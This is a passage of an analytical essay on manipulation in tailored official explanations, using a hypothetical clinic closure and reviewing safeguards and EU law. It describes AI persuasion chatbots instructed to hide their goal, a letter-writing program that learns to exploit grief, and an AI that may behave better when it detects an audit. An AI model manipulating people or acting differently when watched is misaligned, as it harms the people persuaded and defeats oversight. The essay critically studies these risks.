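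An explainer can do the same with information. The residents depend on the city for an explanation as well as a hospital. If the city uses that dependence to avoid some objections, it gains at their expense. It could do this by frightening them or hiding the longer journey, but also by openly refusing to say how long the journey takes.

It is hard to say what a fair explanation would have been. Wertheimer compared the terms of a bargain with the price in a competitive market, but official explanations have no market price. The Haringey and Montgomery rulings suggest a better comparison, because each set a minimum that the stronger party had to disclose. An explainer who tells a dependent person less than that minimum, and benefits from her ignorance, is arguably exploiting her.

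Being vulnerable doesn't make every choice suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists writing about manipulative sales practices were too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the economists considered irrational. If the bereaved woman reads a fair letter and supports the closure, nobody should assume she does so only because she is grieving.

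Manipulation can also occur without exploitation when the weaker party does the manipulating. Children and prisoners sometimes manipulate the people in charge of them because they have no other way to get what they want, but it would be strange to call this exploitation.

### Good reasons, unfairly chosen

In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) describes an imaginary candidate, Peter, who campaigns only with honest, well-supported arguments. He collects data on the voters and shows each of them only the arguments most likely to convince that person. Mitchell argues that Peter still misleads the voters.

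The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in a conversation expect each other to say as much as its purpose requires. Suppose a driver asks the way to the station. A passer-by truthfully says it is at the end of the next road, but doesn't mention that the road is one-way and that cars can't reach the station from there. His answer misleads her because she assumes he would have mentioned this. Mitchell thinks voters will likewise assume that Peter has told them about everything important he stands for. Peter can't plead lack of space, because an online campaign shows people many messages, and he could have used them to present all his arguments instead of repeating a few.

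Voters probably don't expect so much of a candidate's advertisements, and many people would extend Breakey's exception for lawyers and salespeople to politicians. But the argument is stronger for the city, because it is answering a question the residents asked.

Grice also distinguished between quietly breaking an expectation and openly opting out of it. The two letters that omit the journey differ in this way. Someone who reads that the city has left out the change in travel time knows what to ask about.

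Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, argue more generally that some rational persuasion shares the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong. They count persuasion as rational if it meets four conditions. They call persuasion that shares these features a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

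The philosopher George Tsai argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic. According to *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article on doctors and patients, he thinks this happens when the persuader acts out of concern and distrust, conveys that the other person can't reason well enough, and gets in the way of her reasoning for herself. An official who telephoned the bereaved woman with six excellent arguments before she had opened her letter might do all of this. The article rejects Tsai's view on the grounds that someone who offers arguments without manipulation appeals to the other person's own reasoning. That is true of the arguments, but it doesn't answer the objection to their timing. The woman might welcome the same six arguments a few days later, after she has had time to form some of her own.

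### The six letters compared

The table shows whether the city would be manipulating the resident on each account. The last column shows whether it would be exploiting them. These verdicts are interpretations, since none of the philosophers discusses the clinic.

| Letter | Too little reflection | Explainer's own standards | Carelessness about reasons | Hidden influence | Unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
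| Statistics for the nurse | No | No | No, if the aim is to inform her | No | No |
| Neighbours' lives (a real reason) | No | No | No, if the aim is to inform him | No | No |
| Nurses staying together (not a real reason) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Loss, at a low moment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Journey left out silently | Unclear | Depends on what officials believe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
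| Journey left out openly | No | No | Depends on the motive | No | Possibly |

Tailoring by itself isn't manipulation on any of these accounts, despite their authors' disputes. The city can send the nurse her statistics and the man a letter about his neighbours, provided it wants them to see its reasons. Every account also gives grounds for objecting to the letter about loss, although the woman read nothing false and received all the figures.

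The letter about the nurses shows a weakness in the reflection test. The man may think carefully about whether it matters that the team stays together, but the city has given him the wrong thing to think about.

Opinion divides most over the letter that silently omits the journey. Its recipients can reason well about what it contains, so it isn't clear that it engages their reflection too little. Sunstein might well call it deception instead, the word he uses for selling a ticket at "just $199" without mentioning fees that bring the total to $299. On Noggle's 1996 account, the answer depends on what the officials believe, which nobody outside the office can tell. They are manipulating people if they think the journey is relevant and hide it, but not if they sincerely think residents would count the same danger twice.

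The list of recipients, however, suggests why the city left the journey out. An official worried about double counting would omit it for everyone likely to count it twice, including people who already support the closure. This letter goes only to people who are likely to object, so the city can't plausibly claim to be protecting them from a mistake. Klenk's account gives a clearer verdict here because the city chose the omission to prevent objections.

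The open version is mostly acceptable but rather pointless, because anyone who reads that the city has left out the travel time will want to know it. If the city tells people who ask, it has gained little by leaving the time out. If it refuses, it is withholding something they know they lack, which looks like an unfair use of its position.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined at all. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a loose cluster of features, none of which is essential. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain. For the clinic, it may be enough to say that the silent omission withholds a fact people need and would expect to find in the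 letter, and whether to call this manipulation matters less.

### When nobody meant to manipulate

Suppose the city gives the job of writing these letters to a program that tries different openings, dates and omissions and keeps whichever combination produces the fewest complaints. After a few thousand letters, the program has learned to write to people about loss soon after a death in the family. No official chose this or knows about it.

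Most philosophers think that manipulation requires intention. Jongepier and Klenk quote an example from Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend, saying he didn't mean to and hadn't realised he was doing it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that people don't manipulate by accident. On Noggle's 1996 account, nobody has manipulated the bereaved woman, because nobody tried to lead her astray.

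That would make it easy for the city to avoid blame. The other accounts have less trouble with the case, because the influence is hidden from her whether or not anyone planned it, and carelessness doesn't require a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers tracing a program's manipulation back to designers who took too little care to prevent it. This seems right for the city, whose officials decided to measure success by the number of complaints and never looked at how the program was reducing them.

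### Does it matter that she benefits?

Officials who believe in the hospital may say that they misled people for their own good, and they may be right about the hospital. They would be accepting that the city manipulated the woman but arguing that her benefit excuses it. Noggle, by contrast, thinks a sincere person may not have manipulated anyone.

Manipulation sometimes seems justified. Few people would object if an interrogator manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. Jongepier and Klenk repeat Allen Wood's example of a politician whom most of us would applaud for skilfully manipulating a heckler instead of calling security. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use small manipulations to put one another at ease.

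In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He is helping her do what she herself decided to do, and most people would forgive him. But it would still have been better if he had found another way, which implies that manipulating her was wrong to some degree. The benefit to her can outweigh that wrong without removing it. As Massimo Renzo explains it, the wrong is that Irving has made Tonya's happiness his goal but hasn't left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

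The city's excuse is much weaker than Irving's, because the city can nearly always find another way and isn't trying to empty a burning building. A sentence of explanation would deal with any double counting.

Greenspan, another philosopher, describes people being manipulated toward a goal they don't yet share but would if they saw more. The obvious response is to show them more. If the woman sees everything and still objects, the officials were wrong about what she would think.

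Officials may also misjudge what would benefit her. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two separate reasons to think manipulation is wrong: it insults people's dignity and takes away their agency, and it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation with those of outsiders who probably don't. The second reason should make even someone who cares only about the woman's welfare hesitate to decide for her.

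Even a detailed profile can be wrong, so it may not answer the second point. The city may know how she sleeps, what she buys and what she fears, but the transport office's program also had a file on her, and it refused her application over a car her family had already sold.

### Knowing the listener better than she knows you

Noggle wasn't writing about profiles, but one of his observations helps to answer whether an explainer with a detailed profile of the listener owes them more than an explainer without one. It is very hard to tell whether someone is manipulating you, because you have to know what he believes, what he thinks you should feel and what he expects his words to do. Close friends can often work this out, but strangers rarely can. Noggle also thinks that friends implicitly agree not to manipulate each other. So the people best placed to manipulate us are usually people who have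 implicitly agreed not to, and whose manipulation we can detect.

A profile upsets this arrangement because city officials may then know the bereaved woman almost as well as a friend does, while she knows them no better than any other strangers. She is unlikely to notice if they misuse what they know, and they have made her no promise, so they have to restrain themselves.

A speaker owes a listener a stricter duty when she has superior knowledge and the listener depends on her. Understanding people well doesn't create that duty by itself. A good poker player reads her opponents far better than they read her, but she owes them nothing beyond the rules of the game, because they agreed to play and can leave the table.

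A second objection is that stricter duties would reward ignorance. If knowing about the woman's grief gives the city extra obligations, it could avoid them by never finding out. This is partly acceptable, because a city that doesn't know about her grief can't exploit it. The Montgomery ruling shows how to limit the excuse, because it holds doctors responsible for what they should know about a patient as well as what they do know.

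The duty is also fairly specific. An explainer who uses a profile to decide what to put first should also use it to decide what must not be omitted. If the city knows enough about the woman to guess that a sentence about loss will move her, it can also guess that she will want to know how long an ambulance takes.

Teachers have an even greater advantage over their pupils. A good primary school teacher can predict most of the mistakes a class will make, while the children have little idea what she is thinking. She may sometimes manipulate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes the student better at examining her own choices. People tolerate some of this because they expect the teacher's advantage to shrink, perhaps until the pupil can correct her. Klenk notes that we expect adults to give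 children more reasons as they get older, and that manipulating them becomes harder to justify.

A profile tends to have the opposite effect, making the woman and the city less evenly matched as it improves. The city learns more about her from every reply she sends, but she may learn very little about the city from the answers she gets.

Explainers should narrow the gap, but they don't have to close it completely. A surgeon should help her patients understand their own choice and ask better questions about it, but she doesn't have to teach them surgery. The woman's letter should do the same for her, even if her next question is one the officials would rather not answer, but the city doesn't have to turn her into a planner.

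## Ways to keep tailored explanations honest

The bereaved woman can't tell from her letter what the officials hoped it would do, what they knew about her or what they told her neighbours. Most safeguards reveal one of these facts to her or to someone checking on her behalf. Each catches only some abuses, and researchers have properly tested only a few of the safeguards.

### Saying what the explainer wants

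The simplest disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI. A fuller one also tells them what the AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared the two in an experiment with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Participants gave their opinion on one of 60 policy issues before and after a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a particular position.

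Everyone used the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both marking the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, which specified the position to argue for and the method to use, and told the chatbot not to reveal its goal.

Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

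The chatbot lost about half of its influence once people knew what was going on, but that half wasn't necessarily illegitimate, because people may resist even good arguments when they know that someone wants to persuade them. The card also revealed several things at once, and the instruction to hide the goal would put almost anyone on guard. Some of the resistance was sensible. An adviser who argues only one side leaves out the arguments against it, so listeners should give his arguments less weight even if they are all true. The experiment can't separate this reasonable correction from plain suspicion.

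It also doesn't show that the remaining 6.3 points were fair influence. The investors who received tailored stock advice noticed the tailoring and were still influenced by it.

A better test would disclose the aims of two chatbots, one accurate and one misleading. If disclosure mainly made the misleading one less persuasive, it would be helping people judge, rather than just making them wary of both. Advance warning made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments, which suggests that strong evidence can still persuade people after disclosure. But the AI in those experiments was arguing against mostly false beliefs, and nobody had told participants that it was hiding anything.

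Disclosure also has a downside for the explainer. People who saw the instructions found the chatbot colder and the conversation more manipulative, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for it. A city that says it hopes residents will accept the closure could lose support for a good decision, while a less scrupulous city could falsely claim that it only wants to inform people. The researchers therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An honest city would probably be hurt less because it would have no secret instructions to reveal, but the experiment didn't test this.

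A duty to disclose might also stop officials from writing some letters. Few would send the bereaved woman one that admitted, "We chose today because you have been sleeping badly." Disclosing the city's aim would help her less with the letter that leaves out the longer journey, because she still wouldn't know what was missing.

### A short warning about AI

Teaching people about AI persuasion in general doesn't depend on the explainer's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a lesson on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The lesson was a few sentences warning people that someone can instruct an AI to persuade them and that it may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy or another political topic with an AI that usually argued against their view.

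The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

That result makes it harder to treat lost persuasion as proof of illegitimate influence. The general warning contained no information about the particular conversation, so it would be just as true of an honest chatbot, and people might resist an honest chatbot too. Their overall trust in AI didn't fall detectably, which is mildly reassuring. But Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also weakened good advice, and people read it just before the conversation, while it was still fresh.

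A warning like this could make the residents more cautious about a city chatbot. They wouldn't learn from it which fact to ask for, and it might not help with a misleading letter that an official wrote by hand.

### The same core for everyone

The city could instead put the same core text in every letter and tailor only the rest. The core would give the city's reasons, including both death rates and the saving, and the main drawback, the longer journey. It would also list the alternatives the city considered and include instructions for objecting.

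The nurse could then get an appendix on methods. The man's letter could discuss what the closure means for his neighbourhood, including the losses, and say that the city hadn't weighed this. The woman's letter could explain the figures with an example and offer her a phone call. The city could also vary the order, but not so much that one resident finds the journey in the first paragraph and another on page three.

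Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the same options for everyone facing a particular medical choice. Under the usual quality criteria, they should show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies found that people who used these aids scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who got usual care. So a common core of explanation can teach people, though these studies didn't test whether it protects them from a doctor who wants a particular answer.

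The second part of the proposal is to let residents compare their own version with the generic one. If the man's letter said that the clinic closed so that the nurses could stay together, he would notice that the generic version didn't mention the nurses. Comparison would also remove much of the advantage that a persuader in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory gets from private messages.

Residents shouldn't be able to read each other's letters, since one letter would reveal that a neighbour is grieving. The city could instead publish each type of letter, such as the version "for readers who want the methods". If an AI writes every letter from scratch, there are no fixed types, so the city would have to publish the AI's instructions and some invented examples.

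Campaigners have already had to work under partial versions of this. In 2018, Facebook and Google opened public archives of political advertisements, which let journalists and opponents read messages aimed at other people. Facebook also told individual users why they were seeing an ad, but a study by Andreou and colleagues published that year found that these explanations were often incomplete. Facebook tended to name only one of the attributes an advertiser had chosen, usually the most common, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding a more common one.

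There seem to be no trials in which people could compare a tailored explanation of a decision with the generic one. Many people would probably never look at the generic one, even if they could. And including the same core content in every version doesn't help if that content is slanted, as Haringey's consultation document was.

### Measuring what was left out

An auditor could compare the letters for people who don't. She would first list the facts any resident would need, independently of the city. She would then take a sample of letters and record which facts each omits. In this invented example, she has 400 letters to likely supporters of the closure and 400 to likely objectors.

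| Fact | Missing from letters to supporters | Missing from letters to objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both death rates | 2% | 1% |
| Money saved | 5% | 6% |
| Longer journey | 10% | 30% |
| Alternatives to the hospital | 95% | 96% |

For each fact, the auditor subtracts the first percentage from the second. The gap for the journey is 20 points, give or take about 5 for chance, so the city is clearly treating the two groups differently. The gap for the alternatives is only 1 point because almost nobody in either group heard about them, so an auditor who looked only at gaps would miss an omission like Haringey's.

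A gap doesn't prove bad faith, because likely objectors may have asked different questions. To rule out that explanation, the auditor could give the city's system pairs of invented residents who ask the same question and differ only in how likely they are to object. Any consistent difference between the letters would come from that trait.

Researchers have long used matched pairs to detect discrimination. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending nearly 5,000 invented CVs to American employers, who responded to 9.7% of those with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with black-sounding ones. Using the method to look for omissions in tailored explanations is still mostly a proposal. Language models could label the letters and people could check a sample, as Jaidka and Ahmed did for the comments on Reddit.

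This method can miss manipulation through wording and timing. A letter can contain every fact and still open with a frightening sentence on a day when the reader is at her lowest, so the auditor would have to record both. An AI might also behave better when it detects a test, so the auditor should check letters the city sent to real residents as well as replies to invented ones.

### Letting people change their profiles

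Another safeguard is to give residents control of their profiles. The city would show the woman what it has stored or guessed about her, let her correct it, and let her switch tailoring off. She could delete a guess about her mood but keep a request for large print. If she switched it off, she should still get the full generic letter, not a worse one as punishment.

This is a good way to catch factual errors. If the transport office had shown her its file, she would have seen that it listed a car her family had already sold. It also exposes guesses that officials would be embarrassed to defend.

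People can use these controls only if they know about them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2019, 74% of American Facebook users didn't know that the site kept a list of their interests and traits until the researchers directed them to it. After looking, 27% said the list didn't describe them accurately.

A person's control over their profile doesn't limit how the explainer uses it. By correcting her file, the woman might even help the city write a more persuasive letter. She also learns little about how her traits affected the wording by reading a list of them. The man can easily understand "values loyalty", but he can't tell from it that the city left something out of his letter because of that trait.

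### Asking people to explain it back

In medicine, teach-back means asking a patient to repeat the important points in their own words. A good clinician presents this as a check on her own explanation rather than a test of the patient. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again.

An official could phone the woman and say, "I want to be sure I've explained this properly. Could you tell me what is changing, why, and what you might lose by it?" If she answers only that the hospital will save lives, she hasn't understood the whole decision, even if she supports it. The official should also ask her to explain how she could object.

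The trial evidence for teach-back is positive, though the gains can be small. Fink and colleagues (2010) tested a version of it with 575 patients awaiting surgery at American veterans' hospitals. Patients who had to repeat back the key points before consenting scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for those who didn't. Griffey and colleagues (2015) tested teach-back with emergency patients who had trouble understanding health information. It improved their understanding of their medicines and follow-up care, but they didn't feel they understood any better. This is a good reason not to rely on asking people whether they understand.

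Teach-back catches acceptance without understanding, which would look like success if the city only counted complaints. It can also catch an omission, because the woman can't name a drawback that nobody has told her about, but only if the official checks her answer against a full list of drawbacks. It is less useful against fear, since she could repeat every figure correctly and still be reacting to a letter meant to frighten her. The city also mustn't require a correct answer before she can object, because that would make objecting harder.

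### What EU law forbids

Suppose the city is in the European Union and uses an AI system to write its letters. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation and exploitation by AI. The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

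The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding on courts, give personalised messages that exploit a person's vulnerabilities as an example of a manipulative technique. The Act's ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended it. So if a program learned on its own to exploit people's grief, the city couldn't defend itself by saying that no official had chosen this.

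The letter about loss might well use a banned technique, but it would probably still be legal because the ban requires significant harm. The Commission means serious physical, psychological or financial harm, and losing a chance to object to a clinic closure is unlikely to qualify. The case for a violation would be stronger if a manipulative letter discouraged a sick resident from applying for transport and this caused her to miss treatment. Several letters that philosophers would call manipulative would therefore remain legal under Article 5, though they might break other laws.

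A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The European Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" that anyone might experience, but notes that the ban on manipulation may still cover AI that exploits them. Bereavement is presumably excluded too. The woman is 74, so the city could fall under this ban if its system exploited limitations that came with her age, but not simply because it knew her age.

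Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and to what extent to fine public authorities, so the city might face no fine. Enforcement is also at an early stage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in 2026 that several countries had not yet appointed the necessary authorities. In May 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to assess how the bans were working.

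### What EU law makes explainers disclose

Article 50 of the same Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that their chatbots tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that providers include organisations that put their own brand on a chatbot, so the city would have to comply if it offered residents one. But it wouldn't have to say that the chatbot's job was to reduce objections. The required label is roughly the kind that made no difference in the British experiment.

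The rules for systems that recognise emotions have a similar gap. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an organisation that uses such a system must tell people that it is operating, but not why. If the city's chatbot inferred the woman's feelings from her heart rate, as the one in the headset study tried to, the city would have to tell her about the emotion recognition but not that it was being used to persuade her.

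Organisations must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including public services and health. The city would have to label an explanation on its website unless someone with relevant knowledge had properly reviewed it or it had been under editorial control. A private letter to one resident may not count as published.

Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, comes closer to the fuller disclosure in the British experiment. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor, and anyone who targets them online with personal data must explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. Advertisers also need people's explicit consent to use their data this way, and can't profile them using sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

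An ordinary letter explaining the closure would probably fall outside this regulation, which exempts official information that isn't designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. If the city held a referendum on the clinic and the mayor paid for targeted advertisements in favour of closing it, the regulation would apply, and residents would learn who had paid and why they were seeing the advertisement. The mayor could still send different arguments to different people if she followed the rules on data.

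### What people can ask about a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must think it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

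The refusal of free transport could qualify for an explanation under Article 86, because systems that decide who gets essential public services are generally high-risk. The closure probably couldn't qualify, since the planning system compared sites and didn't assess individual residents. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that operators may argue that their system falls under an exception to the high-risk category, which would leave the people affected with no right to an explanation.

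The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. But the rules that classify systems like the transport program as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It is therefore doubtful whether the woman could rely on Article 86 in December 2026.

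She has a better claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer (C-203/22). A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her unable to pay. The Court held that such a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much of it she can see.

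If the transport program refused the woman without meaningful human involvement, the office would have to explain how it had used her address, her age and the car. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. An evasive office could try to exploit this by telling her only about her age, which wouldn't help her challenge the refusal, as the right is partly meant to do. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of the data the office holds about her and to have errors corrected, so she could find the car in the data herself.

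The same law would let all three residents ask what is in the profiles the city used to write their letters. It wouldn't entitle them to an explanation of the closure, because the closure wasn't an automated decision about any of them. For an explanation, they would need national rules on how public bodies consult people and give reasons, like the English duty that Haringey breached.
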